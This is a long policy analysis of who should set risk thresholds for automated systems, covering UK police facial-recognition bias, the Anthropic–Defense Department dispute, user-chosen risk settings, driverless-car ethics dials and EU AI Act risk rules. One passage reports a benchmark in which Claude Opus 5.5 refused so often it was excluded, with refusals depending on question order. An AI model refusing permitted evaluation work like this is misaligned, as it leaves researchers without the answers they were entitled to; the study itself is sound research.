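The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, bought the matching algorithm from the company Cognitec. *Police* (Jones, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the Home Office as the system's provider and the police forces as its users. The forces, which are the deployers here, are subject to the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. According to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf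 of the National Police Chiefs' Council, and the Home Office gives no guidance on thresholds.

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025) revealed how the council had used this power. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that a National Physical Laboratory review had found wrong matches more likely when the person in the search photo was a woman, Black, or aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. In its own documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had reduced the bias, but wrote that it "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

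The laboratory's published results show how much the threshold matters to each group:

| Person in the search photo | False matches at 0.80 | False matches at 0.85 | Missed matches at 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

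At the stricter threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches for any group, but it still missed more Black people than white people, and more white people than Asian people. The figures for each group are imprecise. The test included only 60 Black women, and the 9.9% false-match rate at 0.80 has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

The same change of threshold can be a good trade for one group and a bad one for another, and an average over all searches does not show the difference. In 1,000 searches for white women who are in the database and 1,000 for white women who are not, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 18 more true matches and adds about one false match. In the same numbers of searches for Black women, it finds 14 more true matches and adds 87 false ones.

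The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But the Home Office said that, at the police setting, the algorithm returned a match in over 99% of searches where the right person was in the database. The laboratory found a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences in false matches are large.

### Whether the police had a good reason to go back

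The police have a serious case for a lower threshold. The Home Office says that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at it before anyone acts. If they do this well, a lower threshold would be justified, because a false match adds a few minutes of work while a missed match may leave a rapist free.

But the 56% and 14% figures count every search that returned a face, whether or not it was the right one, so the fall doesn't show that the lower threshold was better. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 in every 100 true matches, while the police lost three-quarters of their leads. Many of those lost leads may have been false, which would support the higher threshold. Or CCTV images may be so much worse than the laboratory's generally clear, well-posed photographs that many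 true matches scored below the new threshold, which would support the police. The published figures don't show which explanation is right. The police would need to count how many leads at each threshold were correct.

The national threshold also makes little use of what deployers know. The argument from local knowledge supports using one setting for a murder inquiry and another for a stolen bicycle, or different settings for clear and blurred images. The council instead chose a single setting for every force. Its members know more about policing than Cognitec does, but they were choosing for the average case, much as a developer would.

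### When the deployer gains and others bear the errors

The main objection to letting deployers choose is that they benefit from a bolder setting while other people suffer from its errors. A police force gets more leads from a lower threshold. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the people at risk from a false match are those whose photographs are in the database, since one of them may become a suspect for someone else's crime.

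Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes one such case, in which Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after a facial recognition system flagged him as a possible suspect. When he complained, the force wrote that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but concluded that it was not racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves before arresting him. This human check is supposed to limit the harm from false matches, yet the force cited it in its defence after it had failed to protect him.

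Defenders of deployer control can reply that a public deployer has professional duties and answers to more people than a private developer does. British police must meet the equality duty and answer to inspectors, a data regulator and elected commissioners, and people they wrong can sue them. That is a good reason to prefer a police force's judgement to a software company's, provided these overseers know which risk level the force has chosen.

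In this case they didn't know for a long time. The Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024 and ministers first heard of the bias that October, according to Jones in January 2026. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found out some 20 months after the draft, only about a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) on 5 December 2025. It called this disappointing, given its "regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". In the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, by Preston, Lowe and colleagues, elected police and crime commissioners also criticised the "concerning in-built bias" once the results were public.

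Things moved faster after publication. The government consulted on a new law and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use facial searches. By August 2026 the ICO was also calling on forces to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

The inspectorate published its findings in November. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The earlier police documents gave 56%, but the two figures may not cover the same searches. Inspectors found that some officers relied on possible matches without making enough checks, that forces did not always record their searches, and that they kept custody images they should have deleted.

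These findings weaken the case for the lower threshold, which depended on staff catching false matches with little effort. When staff don't check matches properly, a false match is likely to do more harm, so the best threshold is higher. Missing records also make the harm hard to measure. According to the police documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these database searches as of November 2025, but a force that doesn't record its searches may not know when one led to a wrongful arrest.

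The government now plans stronger oversight. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) proposes independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the new body will monitor compliance and enforce standards.

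Forces can also start adopting a replacement algorithm in 2027, though officials had expected it to be in operation in 2026. The laboratory found no statistically significant bias at some of the algorithm's settings, but someone will still have to choose one of them.

In February 2026 Jones told Parliament that the Home Office had not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications for live facial recognition. A watchdog can check whether a police force has followed its procedures, but it can't tell whether the force's error rate is too high until someone sets a limit.

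Accountability eventually led to an inspection and a planned law, so the reply to the objection has some merit. But this took more than a year, and journalists had to reveal that the police had reversed their own correction. Deployers would have a much stronger claim to choose the threshold if they published it, along with the number of correct and false matches it produces for each group. The police could do this without giving up control of the threshold.

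### A state deployer against a developer's limits

In the police case, the deployer chose among settings the software already offered. The US Department of Defense, which was using Anthropic's model Claude, went further in early 2026 and asked Anthropic to remove limits altogether. Anthropic accepted lawful national security uses except the mass surveillance of Americans at home and fully autonomous weapons, which can operate without human supervision.

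According to Anthropic, the department would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" and removed the safeguards in those two cases. Tom's Hardware reported that the department gave Anthropic until a Friday to comply or lose a $200 million contract, and threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept the demands.

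On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to make the designation. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says this followed months of negotiations that had reached an impasse. IHRB's *Anthropic’s line in the sand*, a commentary written soon afterwards, notes the US usually applies this label to companies from countries it is at war with. Anthropic challenged the designation legally and kept talking to the department.

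The argument for the department is that an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters and courts for how it defends the country. If every supplier could add its own conditions, unelected executives would make decisions about national defence. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. According to IHRB, the company holds that strategic decisions about war belong to legitimate governments.

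Anthropic's two exceptions need separate defences. Its objection to autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. It argues that such weapons can't be trusted to exercise the judgement that trained troops do, at least without guardrails that don't yet exist. It says the department did not accept its offer to work together on making them more reliable. A developer is well placed to make this objection because it knows how its model fails. The department can reply that it knows more about combat and can run its own tests. In principle, testing could settle the disagreement.

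A more reliable system would only watch people more effectively, so better testing would not answer the objection to mass surveillance. Anthropic is trying to protect third parties from its own customer because it considers monitoring citizens at large undemocratic. Nobody elected Anthropic to do this, but people under surveillance may not know they are being watched, which makes it hard for them to object through elections or the courts, the checks on which the department's argument relies.

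The words "any lawful use" would give these people less protection than they might expect. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that current laws against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the department can change many of the other rules itself. OpenAI's national security lead said the company had intended the phrase to mean the law at the time of its contract. That reading would guard against later changes to the rules, but the existing loopholes would remain. Unlike a hospital, the department wrote some of the rules it would be promising to follow.

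Anthropic also said that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models so far. This makes the demand look less urgent, though the department could reasonably want to avoid a limit that might obstruct it later.

A state is entitled to choose its suppliers, so the department could have declined to renew the contract and bought from a company with fewer limits. Threatening a designation pressures the developer to create a setting it believes is unsafe. A deployer's knowledge of its own work gives it a good claim to choose among the settings the developer offers, but a much weaker claim to demand a new one, especially when the added risk would fall on people outside the organisation.

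## The case for users setting the level

When a developer or deployer sets a single risk level, it applies to people who feel differently about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. Both would enjoy restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A, which takes no bookings, and are certain they can get one at B. Nate chooses to try A, and Kate books B. An assistant that knew only how much they would enjoy each meal and their odds of getting a table could not choose well for both. If it always chose the option with the best average result, it would send Kate to A, even though she prefers the certain table at B.

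People commonly differ in how much risk they will accept. In experiments that Holt and Laury published in 2002, people made ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one. Depending on the stakes and other conditions, 56% to 81% of them were risk-averse, 13% to 29% went by the average payoff, and 6% to 15% preferred risk. Risk-averse people also differ in how cautious they are.

The argument for letting users choose is that they often have to live with the result, and they know things about their own lives that the developer doesn't. Someone with a secure job and someone about to retire may have the same savings and reasonably want to take different risks with them. A system that acts for one of them should take the risks that person would take.

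### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

In the first of their three papers, Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two ways to build an agent. It can be a proxy, which represents its user and copies that person's risk attitude, or an off-the-shelf tool, which the user picks from a developer's menu.

They model the tool on a menu of investments. In an example from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, $676,000 in a moderate one and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest losses along the way would have been 14%, 32% and 44%. An ordinary saver can understand that choice, and the menu leaves out extremes such as holding only shares.

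Whether a proxy is worth building depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious saver discovers that an adviser staked the saver's whole pension on a wild bet, which happened to pay off. If caution is only a way of getting money, the saver has lost nothing. But many people would be angry because they did not want anyone to gamble with their pension, whatever the outcome. For them, an assistant that gets good results by taking risks they reject is not acting as they would.

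Copying a person's choices can also defeat that person's aims. Someone who picks the safest option for every investment will probably retire with much less than they could have had, and they may fear being poor in old age as much as they fear losing money now. The proxy then has to decide whether to copy their caution about this month's investment or their caution about retirement.

The proxy model is most convincing when the system speaks for its user. People treat what a lawyer or personal assistant does as the client's own act, so an assistant that sends emails in someone's name misrepresents that person if it takes risks they never would. A doctor has a different role and doesn't have to order every test an anxious patient wants.

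### Whether a person's risk attitude can be measured

A proxy can copy a risk attitude only if someone can find out what it is. The third paper compares several kinds of evidence and ranks hypothetical lotteries as the worst. They are convenient for developers, who already train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. But Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they played for real money. People also became more cautious as the stakes rose, but only when the money was real. An assistant set using hypothetical bets would therefore tend to be too bold, especially when its user had a lot to lose. Different lottery methods can even give different results about which of two people is more cautious.

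Records of real behaviour are better evidence. For example, an investment assistant could learn from its user's past trades. But the records may not show which alternatives the user considered, and they include the user's mistakes. Some people want an assistant to do what they say they should do, because they know they don't always do it themselves.

Asking people directly about their willingness to take risks works well if the question is general. When researchers asked roughly 22,000 Germans such a question, the answers measured their overall attitude fairly reliably and predicted behavior in experiments with real money. Questions about particular episodes are less reliable because people misremember what they did and tend to describe it in a flattering way.

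A person's answer to a general question about risk is still only a limited guide to their attitude in any one area of life. In the German survey, attitudes to risk in areas such as driving, health and money had correlations of about 0.5 with each other, so attitudes in one area account for only about a quarter of the variation in another. Someone who takes risks when driving may be cautious with money, so a single personal risk setting for every task would often be wrong.

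Clatterbuck and colleagues propose asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and sorting them into five classes. A travel assistant would get someone who answered 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, someone in the middle three hours before, and someone who answered 9 or 10 one hour before. The assistant could then learn from the user's reactions, but it would not apply what it learned about flights to other areas, such as medical decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect this to work better than learning each person's exact attitude to risk, and on balance they favour the tool over the proxy. Users would still choose the level, but from a short list written by the developer.

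Guessing a user's attitude to risk from their profile is a poor substitute for asking. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small language models descriptions of 400 invented people. One, Llama 3 8B, classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. The researchers count this as a success because earlier research also found women more cautious on average. But an assistant that worked this way would give nearly every woman who likes risk too cautious a setting. When the models chose between gambles on behalf of the same people, the differences between men and women disappeared. Larger models may do better, but a user can rate their own attitude to risk from 0 to 10 in a few seconds.

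### What models do when the user's attitude is unknown

If a user doesn't state an attitude to risk, the model still acts on one. In November 2026, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, including Clatterbuck, measured this default attitude in nine models (*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, 2026). They offered each model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and raised the sure amount until the model switched to it. The lower the sure amount at which a model switches, the more risk-averse it is.

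Part of the test used tokens with no value outside the game. The gamble was worth 10 tokens on average, and the sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that cared only about the average would switch at about 9.5. Sometimes the model played for itself, and sometimes it had to estimate what a human user would want:

| Model | Switching point when playing for itself | Switching point when playing for a person |
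| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

Kimi would give up more than a fifth of the average payoff to let a person avoid the gamble, while GPT-5.6 Sol would give up nothing. Two people who give the same decision to different assistants could therefore get opposite choices without knowing why. When choosing for a person, most of the models also switched close to 9.5, although most people are more cautious than that.

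OpenAI's full-size models have moved away from the typical human attitude to risk. In a related test, their switching point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models more often calculate the average payoff and act on it. Older models could usually do the calculation too, but the details of the situation more often changed their choice.

A model's attitude to risk can also change with the stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored risk when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average to avoid the risk. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% to 24%. Someone who tests an assistant with a small sum may find it more cautious when they hand over their life savings.

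Eight of the full battery's 21 conditions used tokens, and the other thirteen were realistic scenarios about matters such as medicine, farming and the model's own powers. Most models treated most of the scenarios as arithmetic problems, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an equal chance of making 80 or 10 that way. It chose the 14, explaining that oversight catches its errors.

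Opus 5's switching point also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for three other leading models. This makes Opus 5 less stable, although the paper's text calls it the more stable model. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In the scenario about its own powers, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

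These results strengthen the case for asking users, since a model's own attitude to risk may be far from theirs and can depend on wording. They are weaker evidence about dangerous uses, because every gamble had even odds, whereas the worst harms from AI are usually unlikely. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

### How users' choices change with experience

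Users of software agents already make a choice about risk when they decide which actions the agent must ask about. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

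Users who move from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong may have learned when the agent needs watching. That would be a good reason to let them set the risk level, because they would be using knowledge from their own work. But some of them may just be tired of clicking "approve", and people who are comfortable with the risk may be the ones who keep using the tool. Interrupting also comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file or emailed a customer.

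### Letting passengers decide how a car weighs lives

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose giving users of driverless cars a dial that controls what the car does when it can't avoid a fatal accident. The settings range from always protecting other people to always protecting the passengers, with a midpoint that counts every life equally.

Real accidents are uncertain, so they also describe a continuous version. The passenger chooses a weight x between 0 and 1 for their own life, which leaves 1 − x for a pedestrian's. The car then compares

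x × (chance that swerving kills the passenger)

with

(1 − x) × (chance that going straight kills the pedestrian)

and takes the action with the lower figure. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The figures are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the second figure would be 0.28 and the car would go straight. A car that weighed the two lives equally would still swerve, with 0.25 against 0.35.

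Contissa and colleagues give a legal reason for letting the passenger make this choice. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life may have a defence of necessity, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, and would find it much harder to justify letting many people die to save one. With the dial, someone whose own life is at stake makes the choice, so the defence might apply. The passenger could still have to pay compensation, and a selfish setting would probably raise their insurance premium.

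They also doubt that anyone else would choose well. Manufacturers would face pressure to protect their customers. If the state made every car impartial, many people might refuse to use one and so miss the safety benefits of automation. In surveys from 2015, people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

However, the dial can produce appalling results. With x at 0.95, a car would go straight and certainly kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death, because the passenger's weighted risk (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095) is greater than the pedestrian's (0.05 × 1 = 0.05). Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful. Although they propose user control, they want each legal system to decide how selfish a setting can be, and would hold the manufacturer liable as well as the passenger if the dial allowed an illegal choice.

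### Risks to people who never agreed to them

The main problem with user control is the risk to pedestrians. A passenger can accept a risk to their own life, but not on behalf of a stranger. Bracanović illustrates the difference with a pizza delivery in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. The customer uses the driver to get a pizza, the driver uses the customer to earn a wage, and each can assume that the other agrees. But the customer can't assume that the driver agrees to be run over so that the customer's car can avoid a truck.

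This objection also applies to much more ordinary settings than the dial. In 2021 Tesla let drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software choose between three profiles, called "chill", "average" and "assertive". The software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to supervise it. In the assertive profile, the car followed the vehicle in front more closely and could roll through some stop signs.

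Tesla recalled 53,822 cars over the rolling stops in early 2022, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to Tesla's recall report, the cars could pass a stop sign at up to 5.6 miles an hour if all the roads at the junction had low speed limits and the software detected no pedestrians, cyclists or relevant moving cars. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature, which it removed with a software update. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, so the profile did act as its users might have. But a child the cameras missed would have borne the risk, and the driver's choice of profile could not make that acceptable.

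In October 2025, Tesla released another bold driving profile, called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its other profiles. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information, and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. That month NHTSA also opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Tesla's driving software had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. The investigation covers the software in general, so it isn't evidence that the new profile caused the violations.

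Making drivers responsible gives them a reason to choose carefully, but only after Tesla has decided to offer "Mad Max" mode. It does not obtain the consent of other people on the road.

### When everyone chooses for themselves

Individual choice can even be bad for the people who make it. Bracanović discusses an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) that personal ethics settings in cars would create a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

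*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) gives an example of three people in two cars, with one person in one car and two in the other. Each person is equally likely to be in any of the three places, and the people in one of the cars must die. If both cars are impartial, only the person travelling alone dies. If both cars protect their own passengers, either car is equally likely to be lost, and the average is 1.5 deaths.

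To see why people would still choose the selfish setting, suppose that each car follows its driver's setting and that either car is equally likely to be the one that decides who dies. One of the three people is called Johanna. Her chance of dying in such an accident is then:

| Johanna's setting | The other two choose impartial | The other two choose selfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial | 33% | 67% |
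| Selfish | 17% | 50% |

If everyone chooses the impartial setting, Johanna dies only in the accidents where she is travelling alone, which are one in three. If she switches to selfish, she survives half of those too, because her own car sometimes makes the decision. If the others are selfish, switching lowers her risk from 67% to 50%. The selfish setting is therefore better for her whatever the others choose. The others can reason the same way, and then all three face a 50% risk instead of 33%.

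Gogoll and Müller conclude that governments should require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected. Bracanović rejects this too, because the state would be deciding in advance to sacrifice some people for others, and a majority vote would not make that right. He wants cars to have no rule for choosing between lives. That would leave users no such rule to adjust, but someone would still have to decide how fast the car drives and how much room it leaves for a cyclist.

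The example wouldn't work if every car carried one person, because impartial and selfish settings would both lead to one death and nobody would gain from cooperating. Pedestrians have no car to set, so selfish settings only make them less safe. Still, the example shows that even a user who cares only about their own safety can have a reason to want limits on everyone's choices, including their own.

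### Choosing within limits

Defenders of user control can accept both objections and argue more narrowly that users should choose freely when they alone bear the risk, and otherwise only within limits that protect other people. On this view, a passenger travelling alone could turn the ethical dial from impartial towards altruistic, because that adds risk only to their own life, but not the other way. If a child were also in the car, the passenger could not choose the altruistic setting either, because the child has not agreed to the added risk.

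Automated insulin delivery is a good test of this claim. People with type 1 diabetes can wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and software adjusts the dose to keep their blood sugar near a target. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G lets them choose a target of 100, 110 or 120 milligrams per decilitre. A lower target helps protect the eyes and kidneys over many years, but it leaves less room for error before blood sugar falls low enough to cause confusion or unconsciousness.

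Both harms fall mainly on the wearer, and wearers can reasonably weigh them differently. Someone who lives alone and fears passing out at night may want a target of 120, while someone with early eye damage may want 100. A doctor can explain the odds but doesn't live with either outcome. The manufacturer doesn't offer a target of 60, which would be dangerous for anyone, so the wearer chooses from a range that experts have already tested. This is close to the off-the-shelf tool that Clatterbuck and colleagues favour.

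When the wearer drives, the risk is no longer theirs alone, because a driver who passes out can kill someone. In Britain, drivers who use insulin must therefore check their glucose no more than two hours before they set off and every two hours on the road. This protects other people while the patient is driving and leaves the choice of target to the patient for the rest of the day. An assertive driving profile has no comparable period when only the user is at risk, because it endangers other people whenever the car is on a public road.

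Insulin pumps for young children are a harder case because a parent who chooses the target is taking a risk with the child's body, so the argument from consent doesn't apply. The parent may still be the best person to choose, because they know how the child reacts to low blood sugar and who will be watching at school. But this argument, like the one for a hospital, is based on knowledge and duty of care, not on the parent's own taste for risk.

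## The case for regulators setting the level

A parent can choose the target for a child's insulin pump, but nobody chooses a driverless car's setting on behalf of the pedestrians it passes. It would be impractical for a pedestrian to bargain with passengers, perhaps by paying them for a gentler setting, because hundreds of cars go by, each encounter lasts a few seconds, and the pedestrian can't see how any of the cars is set.

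The harm is also spread too thinly for most people to fight it. Suppose a bolder setting gave each of a country's 60 million people an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying on the road each year. Nobody would hire a lawyer over a risk that small, yet about 60 people would die every year. Their families could sue afterwards, but they would struggle to prove that the setting caused any particular crash. The case for regulators is that a body that answers to the people at risk, through a parliament and the courts, should decide beforehand whether the time saved is worth 60 lives a year. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) points out that the European Commission itself has called deciding how much risk society should accept "an eminently political responsibility".

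A regulator can also remove the disadvantage of being careful by making a rule that applies to everyone. Without such a rule, a developer may fear that a strict setting will send its customers to a rival. Similarly, Johanna, in the example of the two cars, was safer with the selfish setting whatever the others chose.

In other dangerous industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. Behrens and Özcan found this when they compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. AI, by contrast, relied mainly on companies governing themselves. They add that several industries got such limits late, often after a disaster. The United States, for example, introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

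### A number, a ceiling or a test

"Regulators should set the level" can mean three things. In police face searches, for example, a regulator could set the number itself, by ordering every force to use a threshold of 0.85. It could set a ceiling, such as a false-match rate of no more than 2% for any group of people, and let the police use any threshold that keeps the rate within it. Or it could set the test that the police must apply, by telling them to keep reducing false matches until the burden of a further reduction would far outweigh its benefit.

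Based on the National Physical Laboratory's figures, the 2% ceiling would rule out a threshold of 0.80, which exceeded it for three groups, but would allow 0.85 and 0.90. Police chiefs would still choose between those two, using what they know about the value of a lead.

A fixed score goes out of date quickly. When forces start using their replacement algorithm, a score of 0.85 will mean something different, but a 2% ceiling will mean the same thing. A test also still works after a change of software, and it can take into account circumstances that a ceiling can't. But the outcome depends heavily on who applies the test, and outsiders can't easily check the result.

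Nuclear regulators use both ceilings and tests. According to Behrens and Özcan, American operators must show that the chance of core damage is below one in 10,000 a year and the chance of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. The British regulator relies more on a test, whether risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and judges each plant separately.

### Who judges under the EU AI Act

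The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, support policing or act as safety components in medical devices. The Act's rule on risk management, *Article 9* in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the residual risk of such a system (the risk that remains after safety measures are in place) "is judged to be acceptable". The rule doesn't specify who makes that judgment, but the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must comply with it, so the provider initially judges its own product.

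The provider must remove or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", add controls for the risks it can't remove, and give deployers the information they need. It must also test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" it defined beforehand, though Article 9 gives no figures for these thresholds. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider that sells a system with an adjustable cut-off should therefore probably assess the risk at the highest-risk setting a customer could choose, as well as at the default.

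The draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two providers could therefore follow it carefully and accept quite different risks. The German consultation on the draft ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

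Regulators have some power to overrule a provider. National authorities can investigate a system on the market. Under Article 82, they can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act if it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. However, an authority has to discover the problem first. A book chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*, argues that many of the Act's main provisions leave critical regulatory tasks largely to providers, without adequate oversight.

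None of this applies yet to high-risk systems, because the EU postponed the rules in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education and policing, were due to come under Article 9 on 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission will also issue guidelines on one paragraph of Article 9, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), but that paragraph covers only how the article fits with risk-management duties under other EU laws.

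### When a provider may stop reducing risk

The wording of Article 9 resulted from a dispute over how much safety work is enough. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable because a provider can always add another safeguard, and the draft gave no principled reason to stop.

Their evidence comes from medical devices, where European law already used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers take cost into account. Under the revised position, manufacturers had to reduce every risk as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where a manufacturer should stop. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document, which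 let manufacturers keep weighing costs without the people checking their work seeing it.

In practice, certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this often means little more than good industry practice, which for AI would probably mean the practice of the largest technology companies. Google had announced it would "recalibrate" the AI risk it was willing to accept, because it didn't want to lose out to OpenAI. If the law follows industry practice, a commercial decision like that can lower the legal standard for everyone.

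Fraser and Bello y Villarino would replace "as far as possible" with reasonableness, an idea from negligence law that weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of preventing it and the usefulness that would be lost. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save many lives, but almost nobody wants one. Companies might abuse this flexibility by resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs, so the two want the comparison weighted towards safety. They suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as one way to do it. They also doubt that engineers or standards bodies have the standing to weigh people's rights against a product's benefits. They want regulators to guide that judgement and the people affected to have a say. Their argument supports having regulators set the test for acceptable risk rather than a specific risk level.

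The final Act adopted only part of this. It replaced "as far as possible" in Article 9 with the European Parliament's phrase "technically feasible", and it limits the article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. But it left out the Parliament's proposal that residual risk should be "reasonably judged" acceptable.

The gap matters because the readings lead to different decisions. Suppose a safeguard would cost €300,000 and prevent harm worth €100,000. A plain comparison of costs and benefits would not require it. ALARP might, because a cost three times the benefit is not always grossly disproportionate. A strict rule of technical feasibility would require it regardless of cost.

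*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 article by Teichmann, a researcher at the London School of Economics, chooses the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") reading. On this view, a provider must keep reducing risk until further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit, and must not deploy the system if the remaining risk is still unacceptable. The standard also tightens over time, so some bias may be acceptable until a remedy becomes established, but not afterwards. The same reasoning would apply to a risk setting. If a better model can catch more harms without refusing more harmless requests, the rate of missed harms accepted for the old model may be too high for the new one.

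This is a sensible way to run the Act, but it goes beyond the text, which mentions neither ALARP nor gross disproportion. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", which still appears in Article 15, as equivalent to ALARP, a reading the Commission rejected for medical devices. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues also matched the categories in a 2023 draft of the Act to ALARP's bands, but they called ALARP's place in EU law limited and controversial. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, each provider can choose the reading it prefers and defend it if challenged.

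### Rules for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show they meet these duties. For each large-scale risk, such as help with biological weapons, a company that signs the Code defines measurable risk tiers based mainly on what its model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. The company then explains why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company writes the criteria itself, though the EU's AI Office can question its reasoning.

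California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, also makes large developers publish the thresholds they use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition sets how severe the harm must be, but not how likely a developer may let it become. A company that tolerates a one-in-1,000 chance of such an incident each year and a company that tolerates one in a million could both comply, as long as each publishes its framework and follows it.

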